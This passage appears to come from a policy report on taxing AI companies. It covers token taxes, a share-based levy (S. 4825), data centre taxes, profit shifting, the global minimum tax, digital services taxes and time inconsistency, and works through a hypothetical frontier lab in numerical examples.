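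Greg Casar, the bill's main sponsor, said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that the double test is meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax by changing the definition of a token. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody can define one. Casar also wrote in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage to know what to charge their largest customers. But the bill depends on the market value of tokens, which is harder to establish than the number, especially for tokens sold only as part of a subscription.

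The 3% charge on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $510 million, nearly doubling the company's operating loss unless it raised prices. A 3% royalty would cut the expected gain for the imaginary lab's investors from $8.9 billion to about $0.5 billion.

The bill before the U.S. Congress ties both rates to U-4, an official unemployment measure that also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none. The starting rates apply while U-4 is 5% or lower, and increase as it rises above that level. The tax would fund a jobs programme, which the sponsors want to grow when more people need it.

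This design's weakness is that unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. In an ordinary recession, the tax rate would go up just as customers cut their AI budgets. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax only in extraordinary national emergencies. Investors would also have to guess future unemployment rates before building anything, and a royalty wipes out even the successful lab's rent at 12%, only four times the starting rate.

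The Brookings economists Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a token tax's two aims, slowing AI down and raising money, conflict. A tax that greatly reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI down much. They add that the tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, and that its cost spreads through the economy because businesses use AI to make other things.

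Rep. Greg Casar's article calls for a tax that both slows job loss and pays for new jobs, but at 2% or 3% the bill would mostly raise money. His office argues that the tax would also help cancel out a tax break for replacing workers with machines. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, denies that there is such a break. Muresianu points out in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* that companies can deduct wages in full. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 tax law, gave short-lived assets such as computers the same treatment, but most long-lived assets, such as buildings, are still at a disadvantage.

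That is correct for income tax but leaves out payroll tax, which American employers pay at 7.65% on top of most salaries. So $100 of salary costs an employer $107.65, while $100 of tokens costs $100. A 3% tax on tokens would close less than half of that gap. Casar is right that the gap exists, but whether lawmakers should close it by taxing tokens or by cutting payroll tax is a separate question.

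The bill has academic support too. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, defend token taxes because governments can enforce them and because they capture value where people use AI. A country without its own frontier developer could collect a token tax but could not take a shareholding in OpenAI.

### S. 4825, a tax paid in shares

Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, S. 4825, would give the government half of every large AI company through newly issued shares, so the companies would pay no cash. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000 to the government, and a person who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

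The bill covers more companies than the developers. According to the U.S. Senate text, it applies to any business with more than $200 million a year in receipts from:

- AI data centres
- chips, computers and networking equipment for AI
- models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year
- advanced robots

This would include the chipmakers, which currently earn most of the surplus. The sponsors' summary of the U.S. Senate bill estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. That estimate does not account for any fall in share prices when investors learn that the bill will pass.

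For the imaginary lab, half the shares would be worth $68.5 billion, nearly twice the whole rent. If the lab already exists, it would keep running, because its investors have already spent their money and would still own half of the surpluses. The harm would come with the next model and would depend on how the company pays for that model.

If a company that is already half state-owned sells $100 billion of new shares to build the same lab, the bill's dilution rule requires it to give the government one free share for each share it sells. The government then owns half of a lab worth $137 billion. Private shareholders paid $100 billion for the other half, which is worth $68.5 billion. They would lose $31.5 billion even if the lab succeeded, so they would vote against building it.

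If the company pays from its own cash instead, the government bears half the cost, because it gives up its half of the dividends. The private shareholders gain $18.5 billion, so they would go ahead. Borrowing gives the same result, because the company repays its lenders before either owner receives anything. So the bill would work much like a cash-flow tax for companies with plenty of cash or credit, but it would make it almost impossible to raise money by selling shares, which developers have relied on heavily. Many developers also pay staff partly in shares, and the bill would require a matching free share for each one, even if the company promised it before the law passed.

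The bill would also make companies separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days. Without this separation, the government would own half of Google's search engine and Amazon's shops. The AI company could not run, finance or own shares in any other kind of business, or share directors or enter joint ventures with one. No entity in another line of business could own any part of the AI company. Amazon and Google would have to give up their shares in Anthropic, and Google would also have to give up Gemini.

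Separating Gemini from Google would make the funding problem worse. Google can now use profits from search advertising to fund its AI work, but an independent Gemini company would have to borrow or sell shares just when selling shares had become expensive. Ninety days is also a very short time to split a company of Google's size.

The amount a start-up owes also jumps at $200 million in receipts, from nothing to half of the company. A start-up near that threshold might delay sales to stay below it. Its early investors, who expect most of their investments to fail, would know from the beginning that they would keep only half of each success.

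The sponsors say that companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if AI valuations fell. They are right that the government could not lose money it never put in. In the example, even a stake in the failed lab is worth something. But the fund would bear half of any fall in value, and any payments that depended on the fund's value would shrink too.

Shares also carry votes. Under the bill, a seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and elect as many directors as those shares allow. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety or competition ahead of the company's profits, so the public might knowingly accept a smaller return. According to Thomson Reuters, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that a government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, investigates them and can prosecute them.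 To address this, the bill makes the commission a separate body, requires it to publish its votes and bars it from using them to coordinate competing companies. That deals with some conflicts of interest, but the same government would still set the rules for AI and benefit when AI companies do well.

Companies that underpay would owe 60% of their shares instead of 50%, which is a serious penalty, but the separate $1 million charge for not filing a return is trivial for companies of this size. Buyers who spend more than about $25 million a year on AI products would have to report their purchases, so the tax authority could check a seller's receipts against its customers' records. A revenue tax could use the same check.

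### Taxes on data centres

Data centres are easier to find than tokens, and lawmakers have proposed taxing them in three ways.

The first option is to remove a tax break. American companies can currently deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they buy it. Senator Mark Warner's bill, S. 5054, would end this for data centres that use at least 20% of their capacity for AI, unless they meet a high environmental standard. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation paper by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, estimates that the change would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. It would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 and less each year after that, and in 2036 it would reduce revenue by $1.1 billion.

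The pattern comes from the timing of the deductions. A company that spends $100 billion on equipment and pays tax at 21% saves $21 billion immediately if it deducts everything at once. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years also saves it $21 billion, but in today's money that is worth about $17.5 billion. The company loses about $3.5 billion, and the government mainly receives the same tax sooner. The bill would therefore not give the public a lasting share of AI profits.

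The second approach is a tax on receipts. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which Senator Ron Wyden released in August, would charge data centre operators a "low single-digit rate" on their US receipts. But a company that uses its own data centre for its own AI has no receipts from it, so for the largest companies the plan would estimate minimum receipts from the cost of the buildings and equipment, the yearly expenses and a typical profit margin. These companies would pay tax on that estimate or on their actual receipts, whichever was higher.

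The minimum might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, or where one customer takes more than half of a centre's services and spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter alone, so it would pass the spending threshold. The charge would be lower for equipment in service before 2024, except for the biggest operators.

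A tax on receipts can be a very high tax on profit. Lautz and colleagues show that 4% of receipts can equal 40% or even 200% of net income. At that rate, a data centre that keeps 10 cents of each dollar would pay 40% of its profit, and one that keeps 2 cents would pay twice its profit. The Cato Institute (2026) also objects that the least profitable operators would face the highest effective rates. This matters less at present for Amazon or Microsoft than for smaller operators, and the staff paper proposes excluding small local ones unless they serve tech giants.

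The staff reply that the big cloud companies are building so fast that a low rate will not stop them. That is plausible while computing is scarce, because the companies can pass the tax on to customers. But then developers and their customers would pay much of the tax, and the cloud companies would keep their margins.

The third approach is to tax electricity. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill, H.R. 10102, would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. A centre drawing one gigawatt all year would pay $87.6 million. *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Fulton, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has also proposed an excise on data centre energy use. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia lawmakers have approved one, apparently the first in the country. Meter readings are hard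 to dispute, but they measure electricity use, not profit, so the tax would fall as chips become more efficient, however much money AI makes.

### The argument for ordinary taxes

Brookings and the Tax Foundation disagree about how much to tax capital, but both oppose a special tax on AI. The Tax Foundation mainly argues that the corporate income tax already covers AI profits. Muresianu argues that this tax would fall mainly on "supernormal" profits if companies could deduct their labour and capital costs in full. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that investors will owe capital gains tax if they sell AI shares at a profit.

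The example supports part of this. Suppose the successful lab can deduct its whole $100 billion immediately and carry the loss forward without interest. By year 3 it has a taxable profit of $70 billion, and the 21% corporate tax collects $14.7 billion, worth $11.0 billion today. That is about 30% of the rent, the same share that a 40% rent tax with a 15% uplift rate would collect. The failed lab owes nothing, because its surpluses only just cover the original cost. The real rules are more complicated, and limit how much of one year's profit an old loss can offset, but the conclusion is similar. The existing tax does much of what a rent tax would do, as long as the profits stay in the United States.

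Gordon and Patel are less satisfied with the present system. They accept that a tax on true windfall profits would not discourage the use of AI, but think that such profits would be hard to capture under the current system and that real revenue may be years away. They base their case for higher taxes on capital income in general on a working paper by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner. In every scenario the paper models, AI improves the federal budget, but debt still reaches at least 126% of GDP in three decades, compared with 101% now. AI lowers projected debt most when it replaces workers and the gains go to the wealthy. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary income rates, debt would fall below today's level.

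*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), from the progressive Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, similarly proposes strengthening the existing corporate and personal income taxes.

Supporters of H.R. 10044 can best reply that displaced workers need help immediately, and a royalty brings in money from the first sale. A developer that keeps reinvesting may owe little corporate tax for years. A government could charge a small royalty and let companies deduct it from a rent tax later, though none of the current bills does this. In the example, a 1% royalty would raise $3.1 billion from the successful lab, which would get it back through a lower rent tax bill. The failed lab would owe $2.5 billion, compared with $12.6 billion at 5%.

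### Where the bills stand

Neither H.R. 10044 nor S. 4825 has become law, and neither is likely to before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Casar introduced the House bill on August 6, and it went to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means, according to the U.S. Congress record. Representative Ro Khanna joined its two original co-sponsors on August 20. Sanders published the text of S. 4825 in June, and the Senate has not passed it. If the bills do not become law in this Congress, their sponsors will have to introduce them again in the next one.

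Their prospects have improved since the summer, because Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November. The party plans many AI and data centre bills once it takes control, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an AI Horizon Fund has also advanced since May. In September, Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported that he had proposed legislation to fund it with taxes on technology companies.

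Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC told Leddy that Republicans have mostly stayed quiet about a new AI tax (*Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*). One exception is Senator Bernie Moreno, who has proposed a 100% tax on the state and local incentives that large AI data centres receive (S. 5689, listed in Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?*).

Faivre and Cen point out that tax bills have an advantage in the Senate because they can pass through budget reconciliation, which requires a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. A token tax would fit that procedure well, but the forced break-up in S. 4825 probably would not, because reconciliation excludes measures whose effect on the budget is only incidental. Either bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

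## Keeping the profits within reach of the tax authority

A government can tax an AI company's profit only if the profit appears in accounts it can reach, and a large company has a lot of control over where its profit appears. Sales to local customers are much harder to move. Moving profits between subsidiaries also does little to reduce the value of a government's shareholding, as long as the shares are in the parent company.

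### How a fee moves the profit

Profit shifting means arranging prices and ownership inside a group of companies so that profit appears where tax is low. Gidron, Wier and Zucman describe the usual methods in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*. A group can misprice the goods and services its companies sell to each other, or have a company in a low-tax country lend to the others and collect the interest. It can also transfer patents, trademarks or algorithms to the low-tax company, which then charges the others for using them. This last method suits an AI developer particularly well, because its most valuable asset is a set of files.

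Suppose the successful lab from the previous section, which spent $100 billion on a model and sold access to it for three years, has an affiliate (another company in the same group) in a low-tax country. The affiliate owns the rights to the model, and the lab pays it 20% of revenue to use them. The staff, servers and customers stay where they were.

| $ billion | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
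| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash surplus before the fee | −100 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Fee to the affiliate | – | 16 | 26 | 34 |
| Cash surplus after the fee | −100 | 14 | 34 | 46 |
| Unrecovered balance, 10% uplift | −100 | −96 | −71.6 | −32.8 |
| Rent tax at 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the fee, the lab would have paid $19.7 billion of rent tax in year 3. With it, the lab never recovers its costs on paper and pays no rent tax, while the affiliate collects $76 billion. A fee of about 12% would have been enough to eliminate the tax.

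The fee affects each instrument differently. These are the sums collected, before any tax that the affiliate pays abroad:

| $ billion in today's money | No fee | 20% fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% rent tax, 10% uplift | 14.8 | 0 |
| 21% corporate income tax | 11.0 | 0 |
| 5% royalty | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 5% of the parent company's shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 5% of the operating company's shares | 6.8 | 3.8 |

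The corporate tax disappears because the lab's surpluses now add up to $94 billion, less than the $100 billion it can deduct. The royalty doesn't change because it is a share of what customers pay. A shareholder in the parent company also owns part of the affiliate, so the fee doesn't affect its stake. But if the government held shares only in the operating company, it would lose almost half its income from them. S. 4825, the Sanders bill, would probably avoid that mistake because it treats developing or distributing a large model as an AI business and combines the receipts of companies under common control.

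Tax authorities have a rule against such fees. Under the arm's-length principle, companies in a group have to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge. So the affiliate should have paid the lab a market price for the model before charging for its use. At a 10% return, the right to collect those three fees is worth $61.6 billion in year 0. If the affiliate pays the lab that much, the rent tax collects its full $14.8 billion in today's money. If it pays half, the tax collects $2.5 billion, and if it pays less than about $24.6 billion, the tax collects nothing.

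The tax therefore depends on an estimate of what a new model is worth. Developers sell access to their best models but rarely sell the models themselves, so a tax inspector has few real sales to compare with. Gidron and colleagues note that tax agencies struggle to enforce the principle in general, and that it is often unclear what the principle requires for intangible property.

### What can move

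The fee works because ownership can move while everything else stays put. From easiest to hardest to move, a developer's assets rank roughly like this:

1. A group can transfer the rights to a model by contract. In Ireland, foreign-owned companies reported profits of 667% of their wage bill in 2023, according to Gidron and colleagues, while local companies' profits were about 50% of theirs in 2015. In Puerto Rico the figure for foreign-owned companies was 1,475%. Far more profit than employment had moved to these places.
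2. Changing a company's legal home is also mostly paperwork, but US law makes it difficult. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign company, the tax authority generally still treats it as American.
3. New data centres can go wherever there is land, power and permission to build. Faivre and Cen expect that a tax on electricity or water could lead companies to shop around for low-tax places, including abroad. Scott Lincicome, who also warned about construction going overseas, nevertheless predicts, in comments that Leddy quotes, that American demand is strong enough for companies to build data centres without subsidies. If so, a small tax would probably not drive many away. Existing buildings can't move at all.
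4. Chips are easy to ship, but the US government controls exports of the most advanced ones to China and some other destinations. A developer could not take its equipment just anywhere, although these controls would do little to stop a move to a close ally.
5. Staff can move only if they want to. There is less evidence here, and the departure of some billionaires from California says little about whether thousands of engineers would follow a company abroad.
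6. A developer cannot move its customers. About 170 countries already have a value-added tax (VAT), a consumption tax that generally follows the buyer, according to Bloomberg Government. A multinational customer might buy AI through a foreign office, though, and any customer could switch to an open-weight model.

### How much profit multinationals shift

Gidron and colleagues estimate that multinational companies shifted $1,038 billion of profit to tax havens in 2023. That was 34% of the profit they made outside their home countries, up from 4% in 1975. The shifting cost governments about 8% of their corporate tax revenue.

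The estimate compares the profits that foreign-owned and local companies report per dollar of wages. In tax havens, foreign-owned companies report far more than local ones, but elsewhere they report slightly less. The researchers assume that the ratios would match without profit shifting, and count the excess as shifted. This could misclassify the profits of a very productive foreign company. But earlier work using the same method found that differences in equipment, industry and research spending did not explain the gap. The excess profit in havens in 2015, $616 billion, was also close to the $649 billion of unusually high fees, royalties and interest that flowed into them.

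Garcia-Bernardo and Janský (2021), in *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide*, used a different source, the reports in which large companies list their profits country by country. They found that companies shifted more than $850 billion in profits in 2017, mainly to countries with effective tax rates below 10%, and that poorer countries lose a larger share of their total tax revenue. Before 2020, some companies included dividends from their own affiliates in these reports, so the same profit could appear twice. Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) corrects for this.

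Profit shifting has eased somewhat, but only among American companies, which shifted more than half of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41% in 2023. Over the same period, the share for other countries' companies rose from 27% to 31%. The American decline followed a 2017 US tax law that introduced a minimum tax on some foreign income and limited deductions for payments to low-tax countries.

That law also cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which made shifting less worthwhile, and the two effects are hard to separate. Britain raised its rate by five percentage points between 2015 and 2023, and its estimated loss to profit shifting grew from 18% to 23% of corporate tax revenue. Gidron and colleagues warn that this pattern across countries is only a correlation. Still, a special tax on AI profits would raise the rate on the kind of income that is easiest to shift, so its sponsors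 should expect more shifting than is currently estimated.

### Ireland's corporate tax

Companies shifted about $184 billion in profit to Ireland in 2023, more than to any other country. Ireland's corporate tax receipts were almost €33 billion in 2025, up 17% in a year, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent* (2026). In September 2026 the finance department expected receipts for the year to beat its €35.3 billion forecast "by a wide margin", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026). Receipts in November were a record €10.8 billion, which The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) linked to strong technology earnings and a higher tax rate.

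Apple, Microsoft and the drug company Eli Lilly paid about €13 billion of Ireland's corporation tax in 2024, or 46% of the total, according to estimates in The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026). The top three companies paid 32% in 2017. Corporation tax made up 31% of all Irish tax revenue in 2025, according to *Corporation tax* (Cronin, 2026), a presentation for Ireland's budget watchdog.

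The government now depends on these companies to balance its budget. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026) forecast that Ireland would run a deficit of €11 billion this year without "excess" corporate tax, the part the Council considers unreliable. The government plans to save only about an eighth of its corporate tax revenue.

Ireland has so far done very well from tax revenue that other countries lost, but a decision by one company or the US government could take much of it away. Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, points out that the largest corporate taxpayers have well-established operations in Ireland, but their group structures could change if US tax or trade policy does. He also counts AI as a risk, because the biggest technology companies are investing heavily in it and may not earn the profits they expect.

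A government that taxed AI developers through their local affiliates would be in a similar position, with fewer payers and less certain profits.

### The global minimum tax

More than 130 countries and territories agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they book them. If a company pays less than that in one country, that country can collect a top-up tax to make up the difference. If it doesn't, other countries can. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others began applying the rules in 2024.

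The United States obtained different terms for its own companies. The G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to treat American groups "side by side" with the new system, and in 2026 the other participants agreed to exempt them from parts of it. Broadly, another country can no longer collect a top-up on profits that an American group books elsewhere, but it can still charge its own top-up on profits the group books within its borders.

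The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland's government expects €5 billion from its 15% rate in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. This is good evidence that a low-tax country can raise its rate without losing its main taxpayers, at least when many other countries do the same.

The minimum tax protects an AI windfall tax much less than it protects ordinary profit taxes. Suppose the lab's affiliate is in a country with a 15% tax and has no costs to deduct. It pays $11.4 billion over the three years, worth $9.2 billion today. The group avoids a rent tax worth $14.8 billion, so it still comes out $5.6 billion ahead, and the tax it does pay goes to the affiliate's country instead of the one levying the rent tax. The minimum tax reduces the reward for moving profit from a 21% country to a haven, but a 40%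 rent tax on top of ordinary taxes would increase that reward again.

### Digital services taxes

Some governments have stopped trying to find the profit and tax local revenue instead. A digital services tax is usually a charge of a few percent on the revenue large online companies get from users in the country, so internal fees don't reduce it. More than a dozen countries have introduced one, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The largest payers are nearly all American, so the taxes have led to a trade dispute.

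Canada's 3% tax had been law for about a year, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax, and on 29 June the Canadian government announced that it would withdraw it. The tax could reach the companies' revenue, but the government gave it up under US trade pressure, without any company having to move anything or win a court case.

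A year later, on 26 June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on US companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. He singled out European countries, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026). *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Union, which had ratified its trade deal with the United States the day before, refused to give way.

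It is unclear how quickly Trump could carry out the threat. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he imposed under emergency powers, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. His other options include Section 301 of the Trade Act, which can support tariffs in response to digital taxes. In November, USTR (2026), the US trade office, found under Section 301 that 14 economies were harming American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity, though those cases did not concern digital taxes. US officials would see a token tax that mainly affected OpenAI and Anthropic as very similar to a digital services tax.

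### Which defences work

The simplest defence against an internal fee is to calculate a rent tax for the whole group. The affiliate's income from the fee then cancels the lab's expense, and the tax in the example goes back to $19.7 billion. The tax authority needs power over the parent company and access to every affiliate's accounts.

Limiting the fees is the next best option. A rent tax could let a developer deduct the group's cost of training a model and disallow any affiliate fees above that. The United States already has a broader limit on payments to foreign affiliates, the base erosion and anti-abuse tax. In June 2025, EY (2025) expected a Senate bill to bring more companies under it and raise the effective rate on their foreign income.

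A rule about payments to affiliates would miss some big suppliers of computing, such as Amazon and Google for Anthropic, because they own only a minority of the developer's shares. If one of them raised its prices, profit would move from the developer to the supplier and the rule wouldn't apply. The developer's other shareholders would object, which is some protection.

Governments can also tax the affiliate's profit directly. The *No Tax Breaks for Outsourcing Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would tax more of the foreign profits of American groups in the year they arise and calculate the credit for foreign taxes separately for each country. A company could then no longer use high taxes paid in Germany to reduce the U.S. tax on profits in a haven. This would protect the ordinary corporate tax, but a separate AI rent tax would need its own version of the rule.

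#### Moving the whole company

Anti-inversion rules apply to companies that try to move their legal home abroad. Under S. 4825, an AI company that did so would still count as American if its former shareholders held more than 50% of the new company, compared with 80% under the general rule. It would also count as American if its senior managers mostly worked in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. A company could avoid this treatment by doing substantial business in its new home country.

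This would be a strong rule for OpenAI or Anthropic. A company could escape it only by building up a substantial business in its new home, or by having new majority owners and either foreign management or very little left in the United States. But the new rule covers only companies already above the bill's $200 million threshold. A start-up that moved before reaching the threshold would face only the general rule, and one founded abroad would face neither. The new rule would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, and the text is unclear about what would happen to a company that moved during those 90 days.

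Where the parent company is registered matters a great deal because the bill takes shares. A foreign affiliate makes little difference to the government's half of the parent, but a foreign parent could make the shares very hard to collect. Congress can override the bylaws of a Delaware company, but it would probably need a foreign court's help to make an Irish company issue new shares.

#### Taxing sales

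A tax on sales to local customers avoids most of these problems, because neither an internal fee nor a foreign headquarters changes what the customer pays. The law has to cover sales by foreign affiliates, or the developer will sign its contracts abroad. It also has to specify how to divide the price of a bundle, because a company that sells cloud storage and AI together for $100 will want to attribute as little of that as possible to AI.

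VAT is already in place and does not single out American companies, so it is less likely to provoke retaliation. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that governments should extend it to digital services it doesn't yet cover. But businesses can usually reclaim VAT on what they buy, so it would raise little directly from a law firm's AI subscription. It also falls mainly on consumers and takes little of the developer's rent.

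Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, instead concludes from the failures of corporate tax that AI companies should pay their tax in shares, as he told Bloomberg Government.

### A US levy and a smaller country's levy

The parent companies and most of their senior staff are in the United States, which can also tax American groups on foreign income. It could use any of the instruments in this report, including a rent tax on the whole group or a shareholding. Its main worry is competition, because a charge on American developers' worldwide sales would add a cost in London or Tokyo that a Chinese developer did not bear. The government could instead charge everyone who sold to American customers, including foreign developers, but it would then give up its claim on sales abroad.

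A smaller country without a developer can generally reach only the lab's customers. It could still tax the lab's profit with a formula based on sales. If 4% of the lab's sales were in that country, it would claim 4% of the worldwide rent, or about $1.5 billion, and a 40% tax would raise $0.6 billion. Gidron and colleagues think such formulas could make profit shifting harder, depending on the details. The country would still need the group's worldwide accounts. Other countries would also have to accept the formula, or two governments might tax the same profit.

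Retaliation is the tighter limit. If developers sold $10 billion of AI a year in a country, a 3% levy on those sales would raise $300 million. If American tariffs would cost the country's exporters $10 billion a year, even a 3% chance of those tariffs would cancel out the gain. A large bloc such as the European Union can threaten tariffs of its own, so it has more room to tax than Canada had.

A small country with 2% of the lab's customers could charge 10% on their purchases and take only 0.2% of the lab's total revenue, which would hardly affect the decision to build the next model. The lab would keep selling there as long as the price still covered its running costs. But if every country charged the same levy for the same reason, the levies would take $30.8 billion of the successful lab's $37 billion rent. With even odds of success and failure, investors would expect to lose about $19 billion,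 and they would not build the lab.

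## Acting before the profits arrive or after

A government can claim its share of AI profits now, while OpenAI and Anthropic are near break-even or losing money, or wait until a developer earns a clear rent. It can also pass a law now and start collecting later. Much depends on whose bargaining power will grow in the meantime. In mining and oil it has often been the government's, but in AI it is more likely to be the companies'.

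### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an American economist, set out the best-known account of this shift in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe how it works:

1. A mining company can choose among several countries, and the government cannot extract the ore alone, so it offers low taxes.
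2. The company spends heavily on a mine that it cannot take away.
3. The mine may earn more than anyone expected, and the profits go abroad.
4. Local firms learn the business and could take the company's place.
5. The government raises taxes or takes over the mine.

When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Anaconda got no compensation. Another, Kennecott, had built alliances inside and outside Chile and got nearly full value.

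The pattern is much weaker in manufacturing. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no built-in shift of power to governments. Where technology kept changing, the bargain shifted very slowly, and the companies' power could increase. Mexico's government, for instance, had the most bargaining power before foreign carmakers arrived, because they wanted access to its market. The carmakers' position improved once they had ties to local suppliers and could offer a stream of new technology.

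### Whether AI works like a mine

A frontier model loses its value too quickly to give a government much leverage over its owner. Just after investors have paid for the successful lab from the earlier examples, its future surpluses are worth $137 billion. Those still to come are worth $121 billion after one year, $73 billion after two, and nothing after three. A mine that was also worth $137 billion, but paid out evenly over thirty years, would still be worth about $124 billion after ten.

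*Finders, Keepers?* (Jaakkola, Spiro and van Benthem, 2016), which models resource taxation, predicts low taxes on deposits that run out quickly, such as shale oil. Companies recover most of their money from these deposits under the current tax, so a high rate soon discourages new drilling. The same reasoning applies to AI models.

The developer also has to raise money for the next model. A government that took most of the surplus from one model would soon have to persuade investors to pay for another. That would change if the developer could keep its customers without training new models, which would make it much more like a mine.

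Know-how is also harder to capture. A government that took over a developer would get the model files and some computers, but it would need the engineers to build anything better, and they could leave. Open-weight models spread some of the know-how but reduce the rent.

Data centres fit Vernon's account better. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2% of the country's GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The chips age within years, but the buildings and power connections stay. Developers are also bound by contracts. Anthropic, for example, cannot cancel most of its main computing contracts, so it would probably keep selling under a heavier tax to meet those payments.

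Some states have already begun to withdraw the tax breaks that attracted data centres. Washington State exempted server equipment in rural counties from sales tax in 2010 and extended the exemption to three more counties in 2022. It has since ended the exemption for replacement servers, a change the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. This is close to Vernon's pattern, because a company that already owns a data centre has to keep replacing its servers. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the last exemption for new data centres. That case is different because the companies have not built anything yet and can still go elsewhere.

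Other states have gone less far. Arizona froze its exemption through 2029 (Priest 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). Virginia kept its billion-dollar tax break when it approved its electricity tax (Taylor 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

### The commitment problem

A government that can raise taxes after investors have spent their money will have trouble persuading them to invest. Suppose a government wants the lab built and promises to take only 10% of each year's surplus. It would collect $13.7 billion in today's money, and investors would gain $23.3 billion. Once the lab exists, the government could take 50% instead and collect $68.5 billion. The lab would keep running because its owners would still keep half the surplus. But investors who saw this coming would expect to lose $31.5 billion, so they would not build the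 lab and the government would collect nothing.

Economists call this time inconsistency. It can happen even when a government is honest, because a new majority can change the law in good faith and one legislature generally cannot bind the next.

Jaakkola and colleagues found cycles of low taxes, heavy investment and then high taxes in many countries. Bolivia expropriated Standard Oil in 1937 and then went almost two decades without foreign oil investment. It attracted Gulf Oil by offering better terms in 1955, then expropriated the company in 1969. It cut taxes again in the 1990s, companies found more gas, and by 2006 the rate on some fields had reached 82%. Israel taxed gas explorers at 28% until they discovered a very large field in 2010, and raised the rate to 42% in 2014. After investment fell, it promised better terms.

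High prices explain only some of these cycles. In the researchers' model, cycles occur even without high prices if governments can commit to a tax rate for only a few years and companies cannot credibly threaten to stay away for good. Conoco left Venezuela after the nationalisation of the 1970s, in which companies received about a fifth of their assets' market value. It returned in the 1990s, and its successor abandoned its projects there after another nationalisation in 2007.

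Investors therefore ask for protection before they invest. The World Bank describes stability clauses, contract terms in which governments limit later changes to the tax rules. Companies can also protect themselves. *I'll pay you later* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) explains that if a company delays some of its investment, production and tax payments, the government still has something to lose by breaking the deal. AI developers get some of this protection automatically, because they invest in one model after another.

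Norway relied on its reputation to keep investors. In *Time Consistency in Petroleum Taxation*, Osmundsen (2008) doubts that a proposal to put the oil tax rules in the constitution would help, because amending the constitution takes about four years and a field can produce for more than thirty. Norway raised its oil taxes in 1975 and 1980, when prices rose, and cut them in 1986, when prices fell, for existing fields as well as new ones. Investors stayed because they had come to expect a reasonable return. By 2008, the government was also refunding about three-quarters of exploration costs in cash to companies without enough profit to deduct them from. These refunds resemble the cash-flow tax described earlier, and they reassure investors because a company that has put in less of its own money loses less if the rules change.

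### The case for acting early

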